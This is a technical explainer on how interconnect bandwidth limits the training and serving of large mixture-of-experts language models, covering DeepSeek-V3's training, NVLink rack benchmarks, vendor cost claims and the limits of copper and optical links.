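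The data-parallel formula assumes that every token uses every weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a fraction of the weights, but the copies still have to exchange gradients for all the weights. The ratio therefore shrinks in proportion to the share of weights in use. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 685 billion weights by NVIDIA's count and uses 37 billion per token, about one in 18. Each copy would need about 2.2 million tokens per step instead of 117,000, so a four-million-token batch would be too small for even two copies.

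Computation inside the GPU also becomes less efficient, because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens. If a model processes one 4,096-token sequence at a time and sends each token to eight of 256 experts, the average expert gets 128 tokens. Doubling the number of experts halves that to 64. GPUs are inefficient at such small matrix multiplications, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that treating them as one large multiplication can overstate a chip's utilization by up to a factor of ten. Processing more tokens at a time gives each expert more tokens, while spreading the experts over more GPUs leaves the number unchanged.

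As in the earlier example of a single expert, processing more tokens doesn't reduce expert-parallel traffic relative to arithmetic. An expert with three matrices of d × m weights does 6dm operations per token, and sending the token there and back takes 2db bytes, where b is the number of bytes per value. That is 3m/b operations per byte, or about 3,100 for the experts in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, where m is 2,048. In FP8 on Rubin, the exchange over NVLink takes nearly four times as long as the arithmetic, and the exchange over the scale-out network takes 28 times as long. It is hard to have the switch add up the results, because each token's results come from a small and changing group of GPUs.

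### Choosing the split

The arithmetic leads to roughly the same order of decisions as the tuning guide in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, which describes NVIDIA's training software. Memory comes first, because a split that doesn't fit can't run. Among the splits that fit, the guide recommends dividing the model as little as possible and using the remaining GPUs for data parallelism. It recommends keeping tensor and expert parallelism within the NVLink domain and adding pipeline stages to split the model across domains. It also recommends keeping each expert whole on one GPU and using tensor parallelism only for the attention layers, if they need it.

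For sequences of about 8,000 tokens or more, the guide recommends adding context parallelism, which splits each sequence across GPUs. Below about 4,000 tokens, the overhead usually outweighs the savings.

For a model with 256 experts on a 72-GPU rack, this leads to 64-way expert parallelism with four experts on each GPU. The available memory then determines the number of pipeline stages.

The team then has to run the model and measure. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* found that real programs compute more slowly than a chip's peak rate implies, and that measured communication differed from estimates based on the links' peak rates by up to eightfold, in both directions. The team can therefore rule out a split whose ratio misses the balance by a factor of 25, but has reason to test one that misses by a factor of two.

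### DeepSeek-V3 on GPUs with reduced NVLink

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made to comply with US export rules. The H800 matched the H100's speed in the formats used for AI, but its total NVLink bandwidth across both directions was 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes how the company designed the model and its training around this limit. In practice, NVLink delivered about 160 GB/s in each direction. Each GPU also had a 50 GB/s InfiniBand card for traffic between the eight-GPU servers.

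The team trained the model without tensor parallelism. It used 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so most expert traffic had to cross InfiniBand. To reduce that traffic, the team changed the model so that the router could send a token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. The token crossed InfiniBand once for each of those servers, and NVLink then carried it to the right GPUs inside. Tokens travelled to the experts as one-byte numbers, but the results came back as two-byte numbers to preserve accuracy.

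Even so, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek overlapped the two with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds small batches into the pipeline from both ends. While a GPU computes the forward pass for one batch, it can exchange tokens with other GPUs for another batch's backward pass. Running these exchanges used 20 of each GPU's 132 processing cores, leaving the rest for the model's own arithmetic.

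Zhao and colleagues measured 19.9 seconds per training step, including 2.1 seconds of pipeline bubbles. Each GPU achieved 432 TFLOPS, or 43.7% of its BF16 peak. Most of the arithmetic was in FP8, which has twice the peak, so 43.7% overstates how fully the GPUs were used. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 63 million tokens per step and 1,540 tokens per second per GPU.

NVIDIA later trained the same model on 1,024 H100s with full NVLink bandwidth and got 1,412 tokens per second per GPU, slightly less than DeepSeek. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek's batch was nearly twice as large and its software was built for this one model. Still, it suggests that the NVLink cut affected DeepSeek's engineering workload more than its training speed. With experts spread over eight servers, InfiniBand would have limited speed more than NVLink on either chip.

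### Measurements on 72-GPU racks

The H100 result comes from benchmarks in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. All three runs below trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the software forced the router to spread tokens evenly.

| System | GPUs | TFLOPS per GPU | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,024 | 368 | 1,412 |
| GB200 | 256 | 1,048 | 4,020 |
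| GB300 | 256 | 1,233 | 4,730 |

Much of the gain comes from faster chips. Peak FP8 speed rose about 2.5-fold from the H100 to the GB300, and measured speed rose 3.4-fold, so utilization improved from about 18% to 25% of peak. The larger domain probably accounts for part of this improvement. On the H100s, the 64-way expert exchange spanned eight servers and would have taken nearly half of each step with standard software. On the GB200s, it stayed inside a rack and no longer had to overlap with computation, which freed the memory that overlap buffers would have used. Each GPU also had more memory, so the team needed four pipeline stages instead of eight.

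The time the host processors took to launch work then became the bottleneck. NVIDIA's engineers reduced it by recording sequences of launches once and replaying them.

These benchmarks are less informative about larger clusters. The GB200 run divided its 256 GPUs into four pipeline stages of 64, so it held only one copy of the experts and didn't exchange expert gradients between copies. That exchange limits large runs. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* also points out that NVIDIA doesn't specify a 72-GPU domain for its GB300 measurements. Forced routing also spreads tokens more evenly than a real router does.

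Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Kittens*, provide evidence from outside NVIDIA. They work at Stanford and at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and they tested their own software on 512 GPUs in several GB300 racks. Changing only the code for the expert layers raised training speed from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU, a gain of 41%. (The model isn't DeepSeek-V3, so these speeds don't compare with NVIDIA's.)

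Older software mostly pushes tokens to the GPU that needs them, which suits InfiniBand. The receiving GPU then has to wait for a signal from every sender, and in a 64-GPU group this wait took 135 of the 744 microseconds needed to dispatch the tokens. In the new code, each GPU pulls its tokens from the others' memory and can detect their arrival itself, and the total falls to 638 microseconds. The new code also avoids waiting for the host processors, which took 1.5 to 3 times as long as those in a conventional server to perform common operations.

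In nearly half of the configurations the team tested, a simple program using NVIDIA's standard library beat every specialized alternative except the team's own. Tests that use software tuned for eight-GPU servers may therefore understate what a rack can do.

The advantage was largest when each GPU had few tokens. For a layer shaped like Kimi K2.7's on 64 GPUs, the new forward pass was 2.6 times as fast as the best alternative at 1,024 tokens per GPU and 1.6 times as fast at 4,096. Large runs tend to have few tokens per GPU because they split a batch of limited size among more GPUs. Sul and colleagues expect communication to matter more on Vera Rubin, where FP8 arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast as on GB300 but NVLink is only 1.67 times as fast.

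### Ceilings on the size of a training run

If batches stop growing while clusters keep growing, the network must eventually limit how large a training run can be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated this limit in work connected with the research group Epoch AI. They measured a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The baseline is a three-month run on H100s in eight-GPU servers, with 20 training tokens per weight. The simpler formulas assume about 100 layers and a batch of four million tokens. In the full simulation, the batch grows only with the sixth root of training compute. The simulation also assumes that the GPUs never fail and that the software finds the best possible split of the work. Under these assumptions, utilization drops noticeably beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model without experts and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for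 a mixture of experts.

Training also has a harder limit that more GPUs can't overcome, because steps must run one after another, and so must the layers within each step. Each layer in the simplified model needs four matrix multiplications in sequence, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including network delay. A step through 100 layers therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run can complete at most about 2.2 billion steps. At four million tokens per step, that is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights. At six operations per weight and token, the total is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

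Both estimates are very sensitive to batch size, because doubling it allows twice the tokens and twice the weights, and so four times the computation. If batch size could grow with the cube root of compute, as DeepSeek researchers reported, the first threshold would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this rather optimistic.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 63 million tokens per step, which suggests that batches can be larger than the size assumed in the formulas. Its batch was 16 times that size, even though the run was thousands of times smaller than the threshold. In the bandwidth formula, a batch 16 times larger raises the ceiling about 250-fold, but the formula also divides by the model's sparsity, here about 18, so the net gain is about 13-fold. This doesn't settle how large an efficient batch can be, because a company can choose one that wastes some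 data.

In the simulation, connecting every H100 by NVLink raised the threshold 20-fold, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and 72-GPU racks are a step towards such a network. But chips' compute has grown faster than their scale-out bandwidth. An H100 could perform about 40,000 FP8 operations in the time the scale-out network took to send it one byte, and a Rubin GPU can perform 87,500.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that developers might reach these limits in about three years, around late 2027, assuming the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* has since argued that growth will slow as projects take longer to build.

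Electricity may become a limit at about the same size. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 580,000 Rubin GPUs and 1.4 GW if the GPUs ran at a quarter of their peak FP8 speed, roughly the fraction NVIDIA measured on GB300. Latency would become a limit only for a run a thousand times larger, so power and money will almost certainly run out first.

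### Reinforcement learning

These estimates apply to pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text. Developers then usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each round combines inference and training, which put very different loads on the network.

Generation tends to be the slow part, and Zhao and colleagues call its speed a critical bottleneck. Generation involves many small exchanges inside each model copy, but the copies don't need to exchange gradients while they generate, so they can run far apart, even at different sites. Sending back a million-token answer takes only about 4 MB of data.

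The weights are much larger, and the generating copies need new ones after every training step. Sending Kimi K3's 1.56 TB through a single Rubin GPU's scale-out connection would take at least 7.8 seconds. Dividing the transfer among 64 connections would cut this minimum to 0.12 seconds. But the training and inference software often split the model differently, so the pieces need rearranging on the way.

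Many developers avoid part of this traffic by running both phases on the same GPUs. The training software then has to move its data out of HBM while the inference software runs, and back afterwards. Every round therefore uses the link to the CPU, which matters little in pretraining. When two neighbouring Rubin GPUs each fetch 200 GB from CPU memory at the same time, the transfer takes at least a third of a second.

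Answer lengths also vary widely. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives maximums of 128,000 or a million tokens, with averages of a quarter to half of the maximum. Splitting every answer across enough GPUs to hold the longest one spreads the short ones over more GPUs than they need. NVIDIA's software therefore chooses the degree of context parallelism separately for each small batch, which saves bandwidth on the short answers. It balances batches by both token count and estimated attention computation, because attention computation grows with the square of the length.

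Mixture-of-experts models add one more kind of traffic. Training and inference software round numbers slightly differently, so the same token can go to different experts during generation and training, which makes learning less stable. One remedy is to record the router's choices during generation and reuse them in training. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with eight choices in each of 58 layers, the record takes at least 464 bytes per token, over a hundred times as much as the text.

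## Fitting a served model to the available bandwidth

Serving a trained model takes only the forward pass, so there are no gradients to exchange. But users are waiting for each token, and a set-up that produces the most tokens in total may deliver them too slowly to each user.

### Limits on prefill and decode

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights by DeepSeek's count and uses 37 billion of them per token, or about 74 billion operations per token. At one byte per weight, the GPUs may have to read all 671 GB from memory in every step, whether the step processes a hundred tokens or ten thousand. On Rubin GPUs, at peak FP8 speed and 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the arithmetic and the reading take the same time at about 8,300 tokens per step. This figure doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, because each added GPU increases arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth in the same proportion.

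Prefill reaches 8,300 tokens with one long prompt or a few short ones, so it is usually limited by arithmetic. Decode processes only one token per conversation in each step, so reaching 8,300 tokens takes 8,300 simultaneous conversations, which is a lot for a small group of GPUs. With fewer, the arithmetic units are idle while data is read from memory. Decode also rereads every conversation's KV cache in each step. A larger batch doesn't reduce these reads per conversation, because each conversation has its own cache.

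### Speed per user and total output

The table gives upper limits for eight Rubin GPUs decoding with DeepSeek-V3 when every conversation has 8,000 tokens of context. They account only for the time to read the KV caches and the experts, which hold about 654 billion of the model's weights.

| Conversations per GPU | Reading experts | Reading caches | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU |
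|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 ms | 0.9 ms | 192 | 6,200 |
| 128 | 4.3 ms | 3.7 ms | 125 | 16,000 |
| 256 | 4.3 ms | 7.5 ms | 85 | 21,800 |

Serving eight times as many conversations at once produces 3.5 times the total output but cuts each user's speed from 192 tokens per second to 85. Total output largely determines the cost per token, so a provider can sell the same model at a low price at the slower speed or at a premium at the faster one.

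Real systems lose much more output at high speeds. The research firm SemiAnalysis measures this trade-off with an open benchmark, InferenceX. In one configuration in *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output per GPU from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. A benchmark result for output therefore means little unless the speed per user is reported with it.

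### Expert traffic in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as 7,168 values and sends it to eight routed experts in each of 58 layers. If tokens go out at one byte per value and results return at two, as in DeepSeek's training run, the traffic for one token is at most

7,168 × 8 × 58 × (1 + 2) ≈ 10 MB

With 256 tokens per GPU, each GPU sends about 2.55 GB in every decode step. This takes 1.4 ms at 1.8 TB/s, the one-way NVLink rate NVIDIA announced for Rubin, and 1.7 ms at the 1.5 TB/s it now specifies. Over a scale-out network at 0.2 TB/s, it takes 12.8 ms, which by itself limits each user to 78 tokens per second.

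The same 10 MB per token also limits prefill. At 0.2 TB/s, a GPU can exchange data for at most 20,000 tokens per second, regardless of batch size. Its peak FP8 arithmetic would allow 236,000 tokens per second, and NVLink about 150,000. Prefill therefore also becomes network-limited if most expert traffic leaves the scale-up domain.

These are rough bounds. If the router spreads tokens evenly, one in eight expert choices in a group of eight GPUs falls on the token's own GPU and needs no transfer, compared with one in 64 in a group of 64. Software can also reduce outgoing traffic by sending only one copy of a token to each server. Eight random choices among experts on eight servers fall on about 5.3 different servers, so this saves about a third. DeepSeek-V3's router uses at most four servers per token, which saves at least half.

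Overlap can hide some of the remaining time, as it did in DeepSeek's training run. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network cards handle the whole exchange during serving, which leaves all the GPU's cores free for the model.

Latency has the opposite effect. Each step needs 116 exchanges, two per expert layer, and each exchange has a fixed delay. At 10 microseconds each, these delays would add 1.2 ms, almost as long as the NVLink transfer takes.

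Zhao and colleagues made a similar estimate for 32 tokens per GPU. They counted all 61 layers and a ninth expert that every token uses, and they assumed that computation takes as long as communication. The limit was 67 tokens per second per user at 50 GB/s per GPU, and about 1,200 at the 900 GB/s of a GB200 rack. They call the second number purely theoretical and point out that attention usually takes longer than the exchange when contexts are long.

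### Wide expert parallelism

Wide expert parallelism spreads the experts in a layer over many GPUs, so each GPU reads fewer weights in every step. With eight GPUs, each holds 32 of the layer's 256 experts, and with 64 GPUs, each holds four. Each expert also receives tokens from eight times as many GPUs, so the GPU holding it does eight times as much arithmetic with each weight it reads.

The next table adds the expert exchange to the earlier memory estimates, assuming the two don't overlap and ignoring latency. All three rows use 64 Rubin GPUs and 8,000-token contexts.

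| Arrangement | Step time, 32 conversations per GPU | Step time, 256 conversations per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Eight groups of 8, over NVLink | 5.4 ms | 13.5 ms |
| One group of 64, over NVLink | 1.7 ms | 9.7 ms |
| One group of 64, over the scale-out network | 3.1 ms | 20.8 ms |

With the small batch, the group of 64 on NVLink finishes a step in less than a third of the time groups of eight take. With the large batch, it saves only 28% of the time, because reading the KV caches takes most of the step in either arrangement. Spreading the experts over the scale-out network makes the large batch slower than keeping them in groups of eight. Spreading them looks worthwhile for the small batch, but the table leaves out the 116 fixed delays, which matter most when steps are short.

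SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* describes the same effect on Blackwell hardware. For medium batches and groups of 8 to 16 GPUs, sending tokens over NVLink takes less time than the experts' arithmetic, so software can overlap the two and avoid added delay. A network card with one eighteenth of the bandwidth takes 18 times as long to exchange the tokens, and users have to wait for it.

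Wide groups also free up memory. Each GPU's share of the experts shrinks from 82 GB to 10 GB, which makes room for the caches of 127 more 8,000-token conversations.

### When a smaller domain is enough

A smaller domain works well if the model fits on a few GPUs and its users don't need the highest speeds. vLLM (2026) fitted the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with V3's architecture, on two B300 GPUs, so an operator can add capacity in independent pairs. In prefill with 2,000-token prompts, expert parallelism across a pair processed up to 22,000 tokens per second per GPU, more than tensor parallelism did.

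A large domain may also not help at the other extreme, when a whole server works for one user. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reads about 21 GB of weights per token in a four-bit format. Eight B200 GPUs can together read 64 TB/s, enough for about 3,000 tokens per second. In practice they are much slower, because they spend most of the time starting and synchronizing thousands of small programs.

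The open-source TileRT compiles the whole decode process into one program that stays on the GPU. In SemiAnalysis' tests, it reached 340 tokens per second for a single user on eight B200s, while the fastest GB300 rack running conventional software reached 181. But the eight GPUs could serve only one request at a time, and TileRT supports just a few models.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

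If the same GPUs handle both prefill and decode, a long prompt can delay the next token for other users. Running the two phases on separate machines avoids this, and each pool of machines can use its own batch size and number of GPUs per expert group. DeepSeek's production system works this way.

The KV cache that has to move from one pool to the other can be large. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 values per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes each, that is 70,272 bytes per token, or 9.0 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses a less compact form of attention, stores 516 KB per token, or 66 GB for the same context.

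Moving 9.0 GB takes at least 45 ms at 0.2 TB/s and 180 ms at 50 GB/s. Unlike the expert exchange, this transfer happens once per request, so it delays the start of the answer but doesn't slow each token. SemiAnalysis divides the size of the cache by the prefill time to get the minimum bandwidth a separated system needs. At the 22,000 tokens per second that vLLM measured, each prefill GPU produces about 1.5 GB of cache per second, less than a hundredth of what a Rubin GPU's scale-out connection can carry. The two pools can therefore be in different racks, but the GPUs that share a set of experts should stay in one domain.

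### Keeping the cache outside the GPU

The cache matters more for AI agents, which call tools and read the results over many turns. In the recorded agent sessions that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Most of each new request repeats the previous one. In AgentX, a set of recorded coding sessions that SemiAnalysis released in August 2026, the median request has 140,000 tokens. With ideal caching, the system could reuse 99.2% of a typical request.

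A cache like DeepSeek-V3's would occupy 9.8 GB for such a request. Recomputing it at 22,000 tokens per second would take at least 6.4 seconds of one GPU's time, and probably longer, because attention gets slower as the context grows. Loading it from CPU memory at 0.6 TB/s takes 16 ms, after which the GPU has to process only about 1,100 new tokens.

So serving software moves caches out of HBM when users pause, first to CPU memory and then to solid-state drives. The 54 TB of CPU memory in a Vera Rubin rack could hold about 5,500 caches of this size. Some systems pool the storage, so any machine can load any cache. When possible, the router sends a user's next turn to a machine that still has the cache.

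These transfers can slow the model down. Zhao and colleagues found that loading caches from CPU memory can fill a server's PCIe connections, the standard links between processors and other devices. The network cards use the same connections for expert traffic, so tokens arrive late. According to NVIDIA, the CPU and GPU in the Vera Rubin rack have a dedicated link with 0.9 TB/s in each direction, while expert traffic inside the rack uses NVLink.

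Newer attention designs reduce the problem but don't remove it. Most of Kimi K3's layers store a fixed amount of data instead of a growing cache. But the model overwrites this data as it processes text, so a later request that shares only part of the text can't reuse it. vLLM therefore saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so storage still grows with length.

### Eight-GPU servers and racks at equal speed

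NVIDIA argues that going from 8 to 72 GPUs raises performance even at the same link speed, but its article on NVLink Fusion gives no figures. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* comes closest to isolating the network's effect. The NVL72 rack and the B200 servers used the same generation of GPU, four-bit weights and the same serving software, with separate prefill and decode. At 125 tokens per second per user, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as the servers. It spread the model's experts over up to 32 GPUs, compared with at most eight for the servers. This is an upper estimate of the network's effect, because the rack also has different host processors and 4.4 is the ratio at the most favourable point.

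For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 family, the rack's advantage disappears at high speed. The table gives SemiAnalysis' estimates.

| Speed per user | B200 server, tokens per second per GPU | GB200 rack, tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens, server and rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens per second | 3,754 | 8,980 | $0.13 and $0.06 |
| 103 tokens per second | 1,594 | 1,545 | $0.30 and $0.33 |

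Racks can be good for fast service too, since the DeepSeek-R1 rack was far ahead at 125 tokens per second. The Kimi set-up may simply have been near the limit of its software at 103. A buyer should compare systems running the model the service will use, at the speed it will offer.

AMD's eight-GPU MI355X server shows a similar pattern against the GB200 rack. In SemiAnalysis' comparison on the Kimi models, a million tokens cost $0.039 on the rack and $0.132 on AMD's server at the lowest of three speeds, and $0.075 and $0.184 at the middle speed. At the highest speed AMD's server was cheaper, at $0.258 against $0.334. The two systems differ in chip, network and software, so the comparison can help a buyer choose but doesn't show which of these causes the cost difference.

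### Effects of memory and software

Improving other parts of the hardware can raise throughput as much as improving the network. The GB300 and GB200 racks have the same NVLink speed and number of GPUs, but GB300 has 288 GB of memory per GPU instead of 192 GB, and faster four-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much throughput for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 as on GB200, and attributes the gain mainly to the extra memory, which made room for wider groups.

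Multi-token prediction can have an even larger effect. An extra part of the model guesses one or more further tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. In DeepSeek-V3, 80 to 90% of the guesses for the second token are right, and Zhao and colleagues report a 1.8-fold increase in speed. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that the technique cut the cost on a GB300 rack from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at 150 tokens per second per user. The saving is much larger than the speed-up because a step that yields nearly two tokens can take almost twice as long at the same speed per user, which leaves time to serve a much larger batch of users.

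In the *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, NVIDIA replayed an hour of agent traffic on 24 GB200 GPUs, with contexts of about 200,000 tokens. It added cache-aware routing, speculative decoding, separate prefill and decode, and cache storage outside the GPU. Together, these features roughly tripled output per GPU.

| Comparison | Main difference | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack and B200 servers, DeepSeek-R1 | Network | Up to 4.4 times the output per GPU |
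| GB300 and GB200 racks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Memory and arithmetic | Up to 2.83 times the output |
| GB300 rack with and without multi-token prediction | Software | Cost about 21 times lower |
| 24 GB200 GPUs with four added features | Software | About 3 times the output per GPU |

The rows use different models and speeds, so their gains should not be multiplied together. Number formats can also distort comparisons, because four-bit weights need half the memory traffic of eight-bit ones. A fair test of the network must keep the format fixed, as the DeepSeek-R1 comparison does.

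### Makers' claims of tenfold savings

In July 2026, NVIDIA claimed that Vera Rubin's cost per token is about a tenth of the GB200 rack's (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). The claim accompanied CoreWeave's measurement of ten times the output per megawatt at about 150 tokens per second per user. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that the baseline was a GB200 rack running 2025 software. Compared with a GB300 rack on July 2026 software, Rubin produced about twice as much per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second and about four times as much at 200.

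The cost savings are smaller because a Rubin GPU costs its owner more per hour. Ibarra and colleagues estimate $3.57, against $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. A token cost about 1.5 times as much on an up-to-date GB200 rack as on Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and three times as much at 200. SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's numbers, which came from an engineering sample, but Rubin's software was new and has probably improved since.

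In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) raised NVIDIA's claims for Rubin to 30 times GB300's output per megawatt and 35 times lower cost. The test used SemiAnalysis' recorded agent sessions, but NVIDIA ran it itself. Long agent sessions should suit Rubin better than CoreWeave's single prompts of 8,000 tokens, because they depend more on memory bandwidth.

The November results of MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark with published rules, allow a check of one such comparison. Serving Kimi K3 at 50 or more tokens per second per user, 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second on 100.9 kW, and 48 GB300 GPUs produced 2,210 on 60 kW. The Rubin system therefore produced 11 times as many tokens per second per kilowatt and 28 times as many per GPU. But the GB300 system was handling only one request per GPU at a time, while the Rubin system was handling 32. Rubin's memory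 is only 2.4 times as fast as GB300's, and its NVLink 1.67 times, so most of the 28-fold gap probably comes from software and settings. The Rubin result was still provisional.

HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that 72 Rubin GPUs were 95% faster than GB300 in the September round of the older MLPerf Inference benchmark. This is close to the twofold gain that Ibarra and colleagues found at moderate speeds. In the same round, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs had the highest total on DeepSeek-R1, but the total depends mostly on the size of the system submitted.

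AMD now makes similar claims for the MI455X, the chip in its Helios rack. According to *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026), AMD reports 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 and up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin. The result comes from MLPerf's offline test, which sets no minimum speed per user, so it is much more relevant to processing documents overnight than to running a chatbot.

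### Low-latency companion chips

Some chips avoid the memory bottleneck by keeping weights in SRAM, fast memory on the processor itself. Cerebras' CS-3, a processor the size of a silicon wafer, has 44 GB of SRAM with 21 PB/s of bandwidth, about 1,100 times that of a Rubin GPU's HBM. The drawback is limited capacity, since Kimi K3's weights would fill 36 of these wafers.

NVIDIA sells a low-latency chip as a companion to its GPUs. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Groq 3 LPX rack, which joins up to 256 accelerators through direct links, went into full production in August 2026. Rubin GPUs process the long context, and the Groq chips handle the most delay-sensitive decoding. This extends the separation of prefill and decode to different kinds of chip.

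According to NVIDIA, the combination generated 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000-token contexts in a test by Artificial Analysis, four times as many as the next-fastest platform. The model tested, Gemma 4 31B, has about a ninetieth as many weights as Kimi K3. Reading 31 GB of weights 3,400 times per second takes 105 TB/s of bandwidth. Six Rubin GPUs nominally have that much, but fixed delays keep them from using it for one user. The test is weak evidence of how the combination would perform with a model whose experts have to be spread over many more chips.

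Buyers of special chips also have to guess demand in advance, because changing their share later means buying and installing hardware. GPUs, by contrast, can be moved between prefill, ordinary decode and fast decode within hours. Xiaomi and Z.ai have built their fast services on GPUs instead, using TileRT for decode.

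## Extending the fast network beyond one rack

A Rubin GPU exchanges data with the other 71 GPUs in its rack at 1.5 TB/s and with everything outside at about 0.2 TB/s. Bandwidth drops at the edge of the rack because copper can't carry such fast signals much further, and optical links use more power. Makers have four main ways to extend the fast network or work within its limits.

| Approach | Example | Accelerators in the scale-up domain | Status in December 2026 |
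|---|---|---|---|
| Denser rack with a circuit-board midplane | NVIDIA Kyber | 144 | SemiAnalysis expects it in 2028 |
| Racks joined by co-packaged optics | NVIDIA NVL576 | 576 | NVIDIA's plan is 2027; SemiAnalysis expects a delay or small volumes |
| Racks joined by optical circuit switches | Google TPU 8t | Up to 9,600 | Google has used the method since its fourth TPU generation |
| Faster Ethernet between ordinary racks | Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | In service |

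### Why copper stops at about a metre

Copper wires and their insulation absorb more of a signal at higher frequencies. A receiver can boost the high frequencies, but this also amplifies the noise. Since 2022, NVLink has used four voltage levels instead of two, so that each tick of the signal carries two bits. The levels are a third as far apart as they would be with two, and links of this kind get roughly one bit in ten thousand wrong before correction, according to Finn. The correcting circuit has to collect a whole block of data before it can fix errors, which adds delay.

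A plain copper pair reaches about two metres at 100 gigabits per second and about one metre at 200, NVLink's current rate. A rack is roughly two metres tall, so copper from switch trays in the middle can reach every compute tray but not much farther. Cables with a chip at each end that decodes and resends the signal can reach seven metres, at about three times the energy per bit.

The cables also take up space. In a GB300 rack, each GPU has 18 links with two wire pairs in each direction, for a total of 72 pairs. The 72 GPUs therefore need 5,184 pairs, and the rack has no room for more. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA got more bandwidth from the same cables by sending in both directions over each pair at once. Each chip subtracts its own outgoing signal from what it receives, and must time the subtraction to a small fraction of ten picoseconds.

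Adding more links to each chip is difficult too, because fast signals have to leave from the chip's edge. The largest die that chipmakers can print in one piece is about 26 by 33 mm, with 118 mm of edge, and the HBM connections need part of that. As chips get larger, the room for links grows more slowly than arithmetic capacity, because it depends on the chip's perimeter rather than its area.

### The energy cost of optical links

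A Blackwell GPU has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. That is 14.4 trillion bits per second. At about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, Finn gets

14.4 × 10¹² bits per second × 4 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit ≈ 58 W per GPU

The switches produce about half of this heat, because each link has one end in a switch. NVIDIA doesn't publish an energy figure for NVLink, so the 4 picojoules is the chipmaker Marvell's figure for circuits of the same class.

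Plug-in optical modules use 16 to 22 picojoules per bit, mostly to convert between electrical signals and light. The distance the data travels through the fibre hardly affects the energy used. With these modules, the same bandwidth would take 230 to 317 W per GPU. For a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at 3 TB/s each, copper at 4 picojoules per bit would use 7 kW and optics would use 28 to 38 kW, or 15 to 21% of the 180 kW estimated earlier for the whole rack.

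### Power, cooling and weight

Putting more GPUs within a metre of each other keeps the links on copper but concentrates the heat. The latest version of MGX, NVIDIA's open rack design, supports racks of up to 250 kW. Its liquid-cooled busbar, the metal bar that distributes power, is rated at 5,000 amperes (Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories*). Racks usually distribute power at about 50 volts, so 5,000 amperes would supply about 250 kW.

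Raising the voltage lowers the current, which avoids the need for ever thicker busbars. At 800 volts, the same power takes 313 amperes. Heat loss in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the same busbar would lose 1/256 as much as at 50 volts. The first Kyber prototype, which NVIDIA showed in 2025 as a 600 kW design, would have needed 12,000 amperes at 50 volts. Suppliers are now introducing 800-volt equipment for the Vera Rubin generation, but a data centre has to be designed for it.

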